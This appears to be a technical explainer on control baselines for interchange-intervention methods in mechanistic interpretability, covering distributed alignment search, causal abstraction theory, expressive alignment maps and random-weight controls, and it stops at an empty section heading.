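# Control baselines for expressive activation interventions

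## What an activation intervention is meant to show

In an activation intervention, a researcher overwrites part of a neural network's internal state midway through a computation, lets the computation finish, and compares the output with a prediction. The experiment tests whether the network computes and uses some intermediate quantity, such as whether the first two objects match. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

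Researchers often don't know in advance which part of the network's state to overwrite, so they train a function to pick it, using the same predictions they are testing. A good score may then reflect either the network or the function. Control baselines are comparisons that help separate the two. For example, a researcher might run the same procedure on a network with untrained weights and see how much of the score remains. These comparisons matter more when the trained function is more expressive.

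### Hidden states and high-level algorithms

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, called the hidden state at that layer. Each number in the list is the activation of one neuron. A language model has a separate hidden state at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). The numbers are not labeled, so a claim about what a hidden state represents needs an argument.

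Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully simplifies a complicated one, gives that argument a form. The researcher first writes down a high-level algorithm as a small causal model with input variables, an output, and named variables in between. The hypothesis is that those named variables exist inside the network and play the same causal role there. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the practical motive in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. If a network implements a readable algorithm, the algorithm can support guarantees about how the network will behave.

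The standard test bed is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used to study relational reasoning. The input is two pairs of objects, and the correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if exactly one does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, represent each object as four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 and train a network with three layers of sixteen neurons on the task. The network answers more than 99% of inputs correctly.

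Several algorithms solve this task. One computes two variables, left equality and right equality, and then compares them. Another computes only left equality and does the rest in a single final step. A third copies the first object into its only intermediate variable and leaves all the comparing to the end. Ordinary testing cannot distinguish these algorithms, because each gives the right answer on every input. Their outputs differ only when someone changes an intermediate variable.

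### One swap, worked through

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher alters the run on the base by inserting a value from the run on the source. Suppose the base is (a, a, b, c) and the source is (d, e, f, f). In the base, left equality is true and right equality is false, so the output is "false". In the source, left equality is false and right equality is true, so the output is again "false".

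Suppose we run the algorithm on the base but give left equality the source's value, which is false. Right equality keeps the base's value, also false. The two agree, so the output is "true", and this is the counterfactual label for the pair. Leaving the base unchanged gives "false", and so does replacing everything with the source, so an intervention must change one fact and keep the other to give "true".

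The researcher then does the same thing to the network. They run it on the source and record the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds left equality. They run it on the base up to the same layer, overwrite that part with the recorded values, and run the remaining layers. If the output is "true", the network's behavior matches the algorithm's.

A different pair of inputs can separate the rival algorithms because they predict different labels after the swap, and the network's output can match only one. The base is still (a, a, b, c), but the source is now (d, d, e, f). Under the algorithm that stores left equality, the swap changes nothing because the value is true for both inputs, so the label stays "false". Under the algorithm that stores the first object, the swap turns the base into (d, a, b, c), where neither pair matches, so the label becomes "true".

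Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network's output equals the counterfactual label. Suppose a researcher swaps left equality in four pairs and gets the outputs in the last column.

| Base | Source | Normal outputs (base, source) | Counterfactual label | Network after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, a, b, c) | (d, e, f, f) | false, false | true | false |
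| (a, a, b, b) | (c, d, e, e) | true, false | false | false |
| (a, b, c, d) | (e, f, g, g) | true, false | true | true |
| (a, b, c, c) | (d, e, f, f) | false, false | false | false |

Three of the four outputs match, so IIA is 75%. The mismatch is on the most informative pair, the only one whose label neither input produces alone. Leaving the state unchanged would score 50% here, and so would replacing all of it with the source's state. Both would also score 50% in general when each equality is true half the time, so 50% is effectively the baseline for this task.

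An IIA of 100% means that the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output on every swap tested. When IIA is lower, Geiger and colleagues treat it as a measure of approximate abstraction and advise comparing scores across rival algorithms to see which describes the network better.

### How distributed alignment search finds the part to swap

The worked example assumed that the researcher knew where the network represents left equality. Earlier studies assigned each variable to its own group of neurons and searched through the possible groups. This search can fail even when the network contains the variable, as a two-neuron example from Geiger and colleagues shows.

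Their network computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and it outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Suppose p is false and q is true in the base input, and both are true in the source input. An algorithm that stores p and q separately would output "true" after its base value of p is swapped for the source value. But swapping h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The swap fails because each neuron mixes p and q. Rotating the hidden state by −20° gives two coordinates equal to p and q. If the researcher swaps the first coordinate and rotates back, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true". This shows that the network does store p, but along a direction that isn't aligned with either neuron.

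Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation from data. For one variable it runs as follows.

1. Choose a location (a layer and, in a language model, a token position) and an intervention size k, the number of coordinates to swap.
2. Run the network on the base and on the source and record the two hidden states, b and s.
3. Multiply both by a rotation matrix R.
4. Overwrite k coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state.
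5. Multiply by the inverse of R and let the network finish from the resulting state, h′.
6. Compare the output with the counterfactual label and adjust R by gradient descent so that the label becomes more probable. The network's own weights stay frozen.

Write P for the matrix that keeps the k swapped coordinates and sets the others to zero, I for the identity matrix, and y* for the counterfactual label. The altered state and the loss are then

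h′ = R⁻¹[(I − P)Rb + PRs]

Loss(R) = −Σ log p(y* | h′)

with the sum running over all training pairs. An algorithm with two variables gets two separate blocks of coordinates, and training then mixes swaps of either variable with swaps of both at once, each from its own source.

Geiger and colleagues trained the rotation on 640,000 examples for the hierarchical equality task. In the first layer of a sixteen-neuron network, IIA for the algorithm with both equalities rose from 0.88 at intervention size 1 to 1.00 at size 8. Searching through groups of neurons reached only 0.60. IIA for the algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 0.50 throughout. These figures are the best of three runs and come from the training data, so they show how well a rotation can fit but are weaker evidence about new pairs. Sutter and colleagues later computed IIA on held-out pairs and found a similar pattern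 for linear maps.

Even a perfect score does not show what the swapped coordinates hold. Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the left-equality coordinates to look for the identity of the first object. It scored 0.51, and they concluded that the network stores the relation itself. They ran the same check on BERT, a language model that they tested on whether one sentence entails another. There, coordinates with an IIA of 1.00 for "this word entails that word" split almost perfectly into parts holding the identities of the two words. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the score alone could not show whether the coordinates held the relation or just the two identities.

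A common task for language models is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues test an algorithm with one yes-or-no variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm outputs the second name introduced if the order is ABAB and the first if it is ABBA. Suppose the base is the mango sentence, which is ABBA, and the source is a sentence that introduces Maria and then Tom before Maria gives something away, which is ABAB and ends in "Tom". Moving only the pattern variable from the source into the base should produce "Kristi", an answer that neither sentence gives alone.

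DAS is now routinely used for questions of this kind, and a high score is often taken as the answer. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for instance, takes a high IIA to mean that the model faithfully implements the causal hypothesis. Training a rotation does not guarantee a high score, however. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searches for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic, using a variant of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap. On held-out problems, the swap produced the exact counterfactual answer in 1.6% of cases for one version of the model and 12.5% for another. Such failures are hard to interpret, because the variable may be absent or may be encoded in a form that no rotation can isolate.

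### What the training labels give away

An older way to look for a variable is to train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the variable's value from the hidden state. The network's output plays no part in training or scoring the probe, so a probe can recover left equality from a layer even if no later layer uses that information. DAS instead changes the hidden state and scores the effect on the output. Its main attraction is that a swap that changes the output as predicted seems to prove that the network uses what the researcher swapped.

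Yet the counterfactual labels come from the algorithm, not from observing the network, and step 6 trains the map to make the network produce them. A probe is trained on the variable's value, whereas DAS is trained on the behaviour that the variable's existence would explain. Gradient descent can therefore settle on any map that produces the right outputs, regardless of how it produces them.

A sufficiently flexible map can compute equality by itself. It computes whether d matches e from the source state and stores the result in the coordinates assigned to left equality. It then computes whether b matches c from the base state and stores that result in the other coordinates. After the swap, the inverse map combines the two results and returns a hidden state from which the network outputs "true". The map has made both comparisons, while the network has supplied only a record of its input and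 a way of producing each output.

Testing on held-out pairs catches a map that has memorised individual examples, but not one that has learned the rule behind the labels, because the held-out labels follow the same rule as the training labels. Researchers who use probes had a similar problem. A sufficiently complex probe can learn a task instead of revealing what the network encodes, so they introduced control tasks with arbitrary labels.

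### How much freedom the map has

An alignment map is the function that re-expresses the hidden state before the swap. It must be invertible so that the state can be converted back to the network's own coordinates. The classes of maps in use differ greatly in expressive power.

| Class of map | What training or search can adjust | Assumption about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen neurons | Which neurons to swap | Each variable has its own neurons |
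| Rotations | Which directions to swap, at right angles to one another | Variables lie along directions, which may cut across neurons |
| Invertible linear maps | Directions at any angle, with stretching | Variables lie along directions that may overlap |
| Invertible neural networks | Curved coordinates, limited by the size of the map | Variables may take almost any form |

The step from rotations to general linear maps looks small, but it changes what a swap can do. Swap a single coordinate under a rotation, and the altered state is

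h′ = b + u(u·(s − b))

for some direction u of length one. The intervention measures how source and base differ along u, and moves the base by that amount along the same u. A general invertible linear map allows

h′ = b + v(w·(s − b))

where the only condition on v and w is that their dot product equals 1. Such a map can measure the difference along one direction and push the state along another. Some studies already work with this class. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), for example, the map is any invertible matrix, and swapping individual neurons is the special case in which the matrix changes nothing.

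Invertible neural networks are much more flexible, because the push can depend on the source and base states in ways that no fixed pair of directions captures. Sutter and colleagues use reversible residual networks (RevNets), whose layers each have an exact inverse, and they vary the map's power by adding layers or widening them. A map is expressive if it comes from a large class of this kind. Sutter and colleagues also prove, under conditions they regard as mild, that any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the class of maps is unlimited.

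Researchers still have good reason to want expressive maps. Neural networks are non-linear and need not store every variable along a straight direction. Suppose a network stored one variable as the angle of a point in a plane and another as its distance from the centre. Swapping either variable alone would require polar coordinates, which a rotation cannot provide. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. These shapes alone do not show that a non-linear map is needed, because a rotation with intervention size 2 can swap the whole plane containing a circle, as long as that plane stores nothing else the network needs. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues recognised that researchers might need non-linear maps but thought it unlikely because of the linear connections inside networks.

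### Two readings of a high score

In the hierarchical equality task, the choice of map can change the conclusion. With linear maps, Sutter and colleagues found that IIA for the equality algorithms fell substantially in the network's third layer. With a ten-layer RevNet, it was close to perfect in every layer. The third layer may still hold left equality in a nonlinear form that only the RevNet can isolate. Alternatively, the network may have already reduced the two equalities to a final answer, and the RevNet may be reconstructing left equality from remaining traces of the input.

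*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), later work from an overlapping group, splits a variable into an input side and an output side. The input side is the rule that sets the variable's value for a given input, and the output side is the effect of that value on the output. A high IIA shows that, during the intervention, changes on the input side lead to the right changes on the output side, but it does not show whether the network or the map connects them.

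On the discovery reading, the network computes the variable even without intervention and uses it in later layers to produce the output. The map only identifies the coordinates in which the network holds the variable.

On the fitting reading, the connection comes from training the map. The hidden state contains enough information about the input for the map to compute the variable, and some change to the state makes the later layers produce the output the label requires. The network need not link that information to that change in any ordinary run. The intervention does control the output, so the error is less in the measurement than in concluding that the network controls its own output in the same way.

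The two readings lead to different predictions for further experiments. If the score depends on a variable that the network learned, a map of modest capacity should be enough to achieve it, and it should collapse when the weights are untrained. It should also carry over to objects and combinations of swaps that were not used to train the map, provided the network itself handles them. Deleting the swapped coordinates should damage ordinary performance, unless the network stores another copy of the variable elsewhere. If the score instead comes from fitting the map, it should grow with the map's capacity and the amount of input information in the state. It may survive on a network that cannot do the task, and it is likely to fail on cases the training labels did not cover.

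None of these expectations is decisive alone. A variable with a curved encoding also needs a powerful map, and a map that has learned a general rule may work very well on new objects. A map can also find a variable that the network represents only roughly and supply the missing precision itself. IIA measures the combined performance of the network and the map, so it does not show how much each contributes.

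## What theory says a flexible map can always fit

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some invertible alignment map gives the pair an IIA of 100%. This holds even for rival algorithms that would imply completely different intermediate computations in the network. If researchers allow every invertible function, the existence of a perfect map therefore doesn't support any one of these algorithms over the others.

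The theorem covers interchange interventions, including those whose inserted values come from runs that already contain earlier swaps.

### The five assumptions

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another, even if the list never ended.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different hidden states, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, and for every possible output, some hidden state makes the remaining layers rank that output strictly above all others.
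4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, the order of the layers can match the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Text meets the countability assumption, because a finite vocabulary yields finitely many strings of each length. Digital images meet it too, because their pixels take finitely many values. The hierarchical equality task does not, strictly speaking, since its objects are lists of real numbers. But any experiment uses finitely many inputs, and the theorem applies to that finite set if the other assumptions hold there.

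Sutter and colleagues regard the assumptions about kept information and reachable outputs as the stronger ones. A layer can easily lose information by giving two inputs the same hidden state, for example if it sets all negative activations to zero or has too few neurons. They prove that this almost never happens in transformers at initialization. For any two inputs, the random weights that would give both the same hidden state have probability zero. Since there are only countably many pairs of inputs, the probability that this happens for at least one pair is also zero.

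This proof assumes that activations have unlimited precision, and it covers only untrained weights. It also concerns the hidden states at all token positions taken together. Researchers often swap hidden states at a single position, where Sutter and colleagues only conjecture that no information is lost. For trained networks, the support is empirical. They found no two inputs with the same hidden state in their small networks trained on an equality task.

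The assumption about reachable outputs is easy to satisfy when a task has two answers. If the network correctly says "true" for one input and "false" for another, those inputs already produce the required states. The assumption is harder to guarantee for language models, because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens using a much shorter list of activations. Some tokens might then never rank first, whatever the hidden state. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found this to be possible in theory but rare in practice. The required state only has to exist somewhere in the space of possible activations, and the proof relies heavily on being able to use states that no input produces.

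A network usually has enough room for the algorithm. A layer of sixteen neurons easily holds two equality variables and a spare, though a three-layer network could not hold an algorithm with a hundred successive steps. The last assumption is strict, since even the trained equality network makes a few mistakes. The theorem covers only the inputs that such a network answers correctly.

### Eight combinations and four inputs

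A small example shows why a perfect map exists. Suppose a network receives two bits, p and q, and outputs "true" only when both are 1. It has four possible inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11), and at some layer it has a different hidden state for each. The example assumes nothing else about the network.

Suppose a researcher claims that this layer stores p and that later layers combine it with q. The alignment map must re-express each hidden state as a value of p and a remainder. Let the remainder name the input. Two values of p and four remainders make eight combinations, but ordinary runs produce only four. For instance, input 01 always gives p = 0 with the remainder "01", so no input gives p = 1 with that remainder.

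An interchange intervention can produce the missing combinations. If the base is 01 and the source is 10, swapping p gives p = 1 with the remainder "01". The algorithm now has p = 1 and q = 1, so the counterfactual label is "true". No ordinary run determines which hidden state corresponds to this combination, so we can choose one when we construct the map. We can't choose the state for input 11, because an invertible map sends different combinations to different states. But a network's output changes continuously with its hidden state, so states very close to that one also give "true", and we can choose one of those.

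The same trick works for the other three missing combinations. It works just as well for a competing algorithm that computes the answer immediately, stores it, and later copies it to the output.

| Base input | Ordinary output | Label after flipping the stored p | Label after flipping the stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | false | false | true |
| 01 | false | true | true |
| 10 | false | false | true |
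| 11 | true | false | false |

The two algorithms require different outputs for base inputs 00 and 10. The map can fit either one by assigning different states to the unoccupied combinations. Both algorithms then reach an IIA of 100% on the same network, with no change to its weights or ordinary behaviour.

The actual proof gives the map even more freedom. Sutter and colleagues assign each input a different number on every coordinate, so any one coordinate identifies the input. A separate function reads the variable's value off its coordinate. With one coordinate for the variable and one for the remainder, N inputs make N² combinations, and ordinary runs occupy only N of them (four of sixteen when there are four inputs). Every swap between two different inputs therefore produces an unoccupied combination, which the map can place freely.

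There are always enough hidden states to give each combination its own, because the combinations are countable and each output has a region of uncountably many hidden states around it. The proof then works through the network layer by layer, preserving three properties at each step: each variable's value can be read from its coordinate, the spare coordinates still carry the values of all earlier variables, and the remaining layers turn the altered state into the algorithm's output.

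### Why the theorem excludes networks that fail

An invertible map cannot change what a network does when nobody intervenes. If the researcher maps a hidden state, swaps nothing, and maps it back, the original state returns and the network gives its usual output. The formal definition of abstraction includes this empty intervention among those whose outcomes the algorithm must predict. When the network's usual output is wrong, an algorithm that solves the task predicts a different output, and no alignment map can fix the mismatch.

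IIA is a less demanding standard because it measures accuracy only on the swaps. In the construction above, any swap between two different inputs produces an unoccupied combination, which the map can send to any state with the right output. This works even if the network never answers correctly without intervention. The theorem does not include this weaker claim, but the construction makes it less surprising that Sutter and colleagues also found high IIA in untrained networks.

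### Existence and learnability

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that gradient descent can find one from a finite set of training pairs, or that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. The map in the proof is essentially a lookup table. Building it requires complete knowledge of the network and of the algorithm's output under every intervention, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as extreme overfitting.

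The map in the proof leaves every hidden state where it is, except for a countable set of points that it rearranges. A continuous function that fixes all but countably many points of the space must fix the remaining points too. RevNets are continuous, so no RevNet of any size can equal this map unless the map changes nothing. This obstacle disappears for a finite set of inputs, because in two or more dimensions a smooth invertible function can carry any finite list of distinct points to any other list of distinct points of the same length, although that function may be too intricate to learn.

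An experiment by Sutter and colleagues shows that training can fail to find a map even when one exists in theory. In the equality network, IIA for the algorithm that stores the first object stayed around 50%, which is chance level, even with the RevNet. Additional experiments suggested that the hidden state does contain the first object's identity, so they attribute the failure to the map's limited capacity.

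A likely reason is that this algorithm is harder for the map to fake. A map can fake left equality by making the comparison within each input before the swap. Faking a stored first object requires comparing the source's first object with the base's second, which is possible only after the swap. The inverse map must make that comparison unless the later layers can.

However, the RevNets that fitted the equality algorithms also scored well on held-out pairs, which a lookup table could not do. These maps must have captured some regularity in the network, the task, or both, and the theorem does not establish which. It implies that a perfect fit provides no evidence when the class of maps is unlimited, but not that a particular high-scoring RevNet created its variable instead of recovering it from the network.

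### The older triviality arguments

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the problem with alignment maps to a similar problem in an older philosophical debate about what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to run a particular computation. An early answer required only a mapping from the system's physical states to the computation's states, such that each physical change corresponds to a computational step. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this condition is so weak that it makes the notion of running a computation trivial.

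Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A and B, and a cooling stone passes through four temperatures. If we label the first and third temperatures A and the second and fourth B, the stone has "run" the program. Different labels would make it run a different program, so the person who assigns the labels has done all the computing.

David Chalmers replied that a computation has more structure than a sequence of labels. On his account, a computation's state has several components, each of which must correspond to a part of the physical system, and the causal relations among those parts must mirror the rules of the computation. The stone's single temperature has no parts that could play these roles. The labels also don't specify what would have happened if the stone had started in a state it never entered.

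Interchange interventions seem to meet Chalmers's standard. Each variable has its own coordinates, the swap changes the computation, and the predictions extend to combinations that never occur in an ordinary run. The theorem shows that these requirements still exclude very little if the "parts" can be coordinates of any invertible function. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the original ones. It is narrower in one respect, because the network must already give the same answers as the algorithm, whereas the stone could count as running any program.

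### Implementation relative to a class of maps

Geiger and colleagues respond with a definition of implementation that has the choice of maps built into it. The first part covers the simple case, in which each variable has its own group of neurons. Write L for the network, H for the algorithm, i for an intervention on the network's groups, and ω(i) for the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Let τ be the function that reads the algorithm's variables off the network's state. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

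τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every such intervention. In words, intervening on the network and then reading off the variables gives the same result as intervening on the algorithm directly.

They illustrate this with a handmade network for hierarchical equality. Two of its neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). These values are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so the two neurons together represent left equality without any change of coordinates.

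Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this directly, so the second part of the definition allows a translation, which plays the role of an alignment map. The network implements the algorithm relative to a class C of translations if the algorithm is an abstraction of the network after some translation in C is applied. The original form of DAS tests this hypothesis with C restricted to rotations. If C contains every invertible function, the theorem applies and the hypothesis is nearly trivial.

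Another of their examples, a circuit for the equality task, shows how much a translation can do. The circuit has two intermediate variables. D₁ records left equality, and D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The output copies D₂, and nothing reads D₁. Overwriting D₁ does not change the output, so by ordinary standards this circuit does not use left equality.

We can rewrite the pair (D₁, D₂) as (left, right), where left is D₁ and right is true when D₁ and D₂ agree. This mapping is invertible, and right is true exactly when the third and fourth objects match. If the base has left true and right false, its D₂ is false. Swapping in left from a source where it is false makes left and right both false. Because they now agree, translating back makes D₂ true, and the circuit outputs "true". This is the counterfactual label from the algorithm that computes both equalities.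 The swap changed only left equality in the new coordinates, but it also overwrote the final answer in the circuit.

Geiger and colleagues accept this as implementation. They hold that a causal explanation identifies what one could manipulate to control an outcome, and what would happen if things were different. The translated circuit passes this test perfectly. One can also set either equality without disturbing the other. They grant that many people will feel the circuit does not really run the algorithm, but they take this to be a judgement about whether the explanation is good.

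The definition answers the theorem by clearing up an apparent contradiction. "Every algorithm fits this network" is a claim about all invertible functions, while "only the equality algorithms fit" is a claim about rotations, so both can be true. But researchers still have to choose a class of maps, and neither the definition nor the appeal to control settles which one. In the two-bit network, the algorithm that stores p and the algorithm that stores the answer both offer perfect control, each through its own map, so control alone can't distinguish between them.

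Geiger and colleagues propose a further standard for choosing a class of maps. Researchers seldom want to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs. They observe a sample of behaviour and want to predict the rest, or to predict what the system will do after more training, and the task itself often has no sharp boundary. A map helps with such predictions, they argue, when its coordinates are native to how the system works, and the right class may differ between brains and artificial networks or between tasks. Experiments on new inputs can test this, so the standard does more than restate the researcher's choice. Without such experiments, choosing a class means assuming something about how the network encodes information. Sutter and colleagues likewise conclude from the theorem that causal abstraction has no content without an assumption of that kind.

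Settling on linear maps by convention would exclude variables that a network stores in a non-linear form. Geiger and colleagues point to small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. A linear map cannot separate the two. But they know of no pretrained language model in which anyone has found a causal variable in a non-linear form. Linear maps may therefore miss little in the models that researchers most often study, although a search limited to linear maps would not find any exceptions.

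Geiger and colleagues also suggest that the perfect maps are hard to find in practice, because RevNets could not learn the interventions. That was the result for the algorithm that stores the first object, but the results for the equality algorithms were near-perfect. For the equality algorithms, difficulty of training therefore offers little protection against a spurious fit.

### Which changes of coordinates are harmless

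*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) starts from a correct abstraction and shows how much its coordinates can change before it breaks. It covers representations divided into blocks, which are groups of coordinates that each hold one concept. The question comes from identifiability theory, which studies when a learned representation recovers the factors that generated the data. Some methods provably recover each block as a whole but leave the coordinates inside it undetermined. Two models may then store the same concept in differently arranged blocks, and the same intervention may not have the same meaning in both.

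Zaghw and colleagues prove that a change of coordinates preserves every abstraction built on the blocks if and only if it consists of two steps. The first applies any invertible function, linear or not, within each block. The second may move coordinates to new positions, provided that the researcher keeps track of where each block went. A change that mixes information between blocks in any other way breaks at least one abstraction.

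A two-bit example shows what goes wrong. Suppose we replace (x₁, x₂) with (y₁, y₂), where y₂ = x₂ and y₁ is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 otherwise. In the old coordinates, "set x₁ to 0" writes a fixed value to one coordinate. In the new ones, it becomes "copy y₂ into y₁", so the value written depends on the current state. Recovering x₁ also requires both new coordinates, so x₁ no longer has its own block. The translation in the circuit example has the same form, with "agree" in place of "differ".

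The guarantee is about all abstractions at once, so a forbidden change may still preserve a particular one. Suppose one concept is whether x₁ and x₂ differ, and the change flips both bits whenever x₃ is 1. The change mixes x₃ into the first block, but flipping both bits doesn't affect whether they differ.

The theorem assumes a deterministic causal model, fixed blocks, an exact abstraction that is already known, and interventions that replace whole blocks. Zaghw and colleagues do not show how to learn any of these from data. They also ran a small experiment with autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. They trained one reference model and ten others on synthetic data with two known concepts, and kept the four of the ten that reconstructed the data accurately. They then changed a concept in the reference model and transferred the edit to those four, block by block. The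 edited outputs differed from the exact ones by at most 1.2% of the variance in the data, compared with 0.7% to 0.8% for plain reconstruction. The autoencoders had the same additive structure as the data, and labelled examples identified the blocks, so the result illustrates the theorem under favourable conditions.

Suppose a researcher finds a rotation and then adds an invertible non-linear function that acts separately within each block. By the block theorem, every interchange intervention gives the same result as before, because the source's block passes through the function and then back through its inverse. A RevNet can therefore improve on the best rotation's score only by mixing coordinates across the rotation's blocks. That mixing may be legitimate, as in the earlier example of an angle and a distance, or it may build a variable out of the final answer, as in the circuit example.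 The block theorem cannot distinguish the two cases because it takes the correct blocks as given, whereas an alignment map has to find them.

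## Networks known to lack the algorithm and networks built to contain it

Researchers can test an alignment method on networks where they know the right answer in advance. They need such tests because nobody has a list of the variables that an ordinary trained network uses, so they can't check its alignment map against the truth. An untrained network hasn't learned the algorithm, so if the method scores high there, something other than the algorithm must explain the score. Researchers can also build a network around a chosen variable, and a low score there means that the method missed it.

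The first check is the random-initialization control. The researcher fits a new alignment map to a randomly initialized network with the same architecture, keeping the input pairs, class of maps, intervention size and number of training steps the same. The map has to be new because the control measures how high the method can score when there is no learned variable to find.

### Rotations on random weights

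The paper that introduced DAS already included this control. Geiger and colleagues froze untrained networks that performed at chance (50%) on the hierarchical equality task and trained rotations on them. They kept the input at sixteen numbers and varied the width of the hidden layer. Training the rotation did not raise IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. They had predicted this, reasoning that more random neurons give DAS more random structure to search through.

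They took the experiment as evidence that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". The results from the small networks support that conclusion, but those from the wide networks are evidence against it. The trained equality networks in the same paper were also small, with sixteen or thirty-two neurons per layer.

This is probably because a wide random layer already contains rough versions of many functions of the input. The handmade equality network described earlier used two neurons whose activations add up to the distance between two numbers, which is zero when the numbers match. Random weights almost never produce such a pair exactly, but with thousands of random neurons, some weighted sum of activations will come close to the distance, and a rotation can turn that sum into a coordinate. A wide layer also offers more directions in which to push the output. Language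 models have wide layers, so choosing a rotation does not by itself rule out the fitting reading.

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a variant of DAS that learns the intervention size along with the rotation. The paper applied it to Alpaca, a version of the seven-billion-parameter language model LLaMA tuned to follow instructions. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. An algorithm that checks the amount against each price separately reached an IIA of 0.86, and one that stores only the check against the lower price reached 0.90. An algorithm that stores the midpoint of the range reached 0.70, and one that stores the range as a whole reached 0.72.

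Wu and colleagues first calibrated these numbers by replacing the learned rotation with a random one. At one of the best locations, IIA for the algorithm with two checks fell from 0.83 to 0.53. A random rotation scored about 0.60 for the rival algorithms, because their counterfactual labels are less evenly balanced. This baseline shows that swapping arbitrary directions is not enough to produce the higher score. It can't show how well a trained rotation would score on a network that lacks the algorithm, because it removes the training along with the structure that training found. Training has many parameters to adjust, since the rotation matrix for each location has 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million entries.

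Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights. The model's accuracy on the task was near 0% because it almost never produced "yes" or "no". After they trained the rotation, IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token position. Always giving the most frequent label would score 66%. The rotation could make the network answer "yes" or "no", but could not make it distinguish between them. Wu and colleagues could just as easily steer the network to "dog" and "give".

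The 69% that Boundless DAS reaches on random weights is only three points above the dummy, though it looks striking beside the model's own accuracy of 0%. It is also the best result among many token positions, and that selection inflates the score. This is therefore weak evidence that Boundless DAS beats chance there. The baseline should be the best constant answer, not the accuracy of the untouched network.

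The fitted rotation then dropped to 0% on every robustness check that Wu and colleagues had used for Alpaca, such as changing the prices in the prompt, and when they applied it to a second LLaMA with different random weights. The result on the second LLaMA is weaker evidence than it seems, because there is no reason to expect a rotation fitted to one network's coordinates to work on another's, even if both networks are trained and contain the variable. Fitting a new rotation to the second random network would have been a better replication. Wu and colleagues concluded that the structure they found had arisen by chance, and they suspected that very large models would be more prone to this.

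### Expressive maps on random weights

Sutter and colleagues fitted RevNets, the invertible neural networks introduced earlier, to an untrained version of their equality network, using the algorithm that computes both equalities. They intervened in the first layer and swapped eight coordinates for each variable. The most complex RevNet reached an IIA of more than 80%. Chance is about 50%, so it gained at least 30 of the 50 points between chance and a perfect score without any training of the equality network.

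In Sutter and colleagues' network, this map acts on the first hidden state, which is the input multiplied by a weight matrix, before any non-linear step. The input has sixteen numbers and the layer has sixteen neurons, so the matrix is square, and a random square matrix is invertible with probability one. The untrained layer therefore preserves all four objects in scrambled coordinates, without any comparison between them. If an intervention there behaves as though it swapped left equality, the comparison happened either in the map or in the later layers, whose random weights were never trained to compare anything.

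The same thing happens in language models. Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of models released with snapshots saved during training. The models ranged from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the task was indirect object identification (IOI). The algorithm stores whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, and they intervened in the middle layer.

| Pythia models | Can the model do the task? | IIA with a RevNet |
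|---|---|---|
| Untrained, all four sizes | No | Perfect |
| Trained, 31M and 70M | No | Lower than when untrained |
| Trained, 160M and 410M | Yes | Near perfect |

A perfect score on random weights is possible because an untrained language model, though it produces nonsense, still carries a detailed record of what it has read. It gives each token its own random vector. Each layer then adds its result to the running state instead of replacing it, and random attention spreads traces of earlier tokens to later positions. The earlier proof showed that untrained transformers almost never give two inputs the same hidden state, so this record almost always identifies the input exactly, at least with unlimited precision and all positions taken together.

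A good score also requires control over the output. A language model ranks tokens by comparing its last hidden state with a fixed list of weights for each token, so even a random network probably has some middle-layer hidden state that would make it rank "Kristi" first. In the main experiment, the training and test sentences share names, so the map can learn one such state for each name. It takes the two names from the base and the order from the source, then returns the state for the name that the algorithm would choose. The random network supplies a record of the sentence and a fixed response to each state, but its ordinary behaviour doesn't connect the two.

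The random network is thus the clearest case of a high IIA that comes from fitting the map rather than from an algorithm in the network. A flexible map needs activations that preserve information about the input and can be changed to control the output, and random weights usually provide both. Even a network that performs the task poorly can have a high IIA, because the map can perform the computation missing from the network.

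### Trained models that cannot do the task

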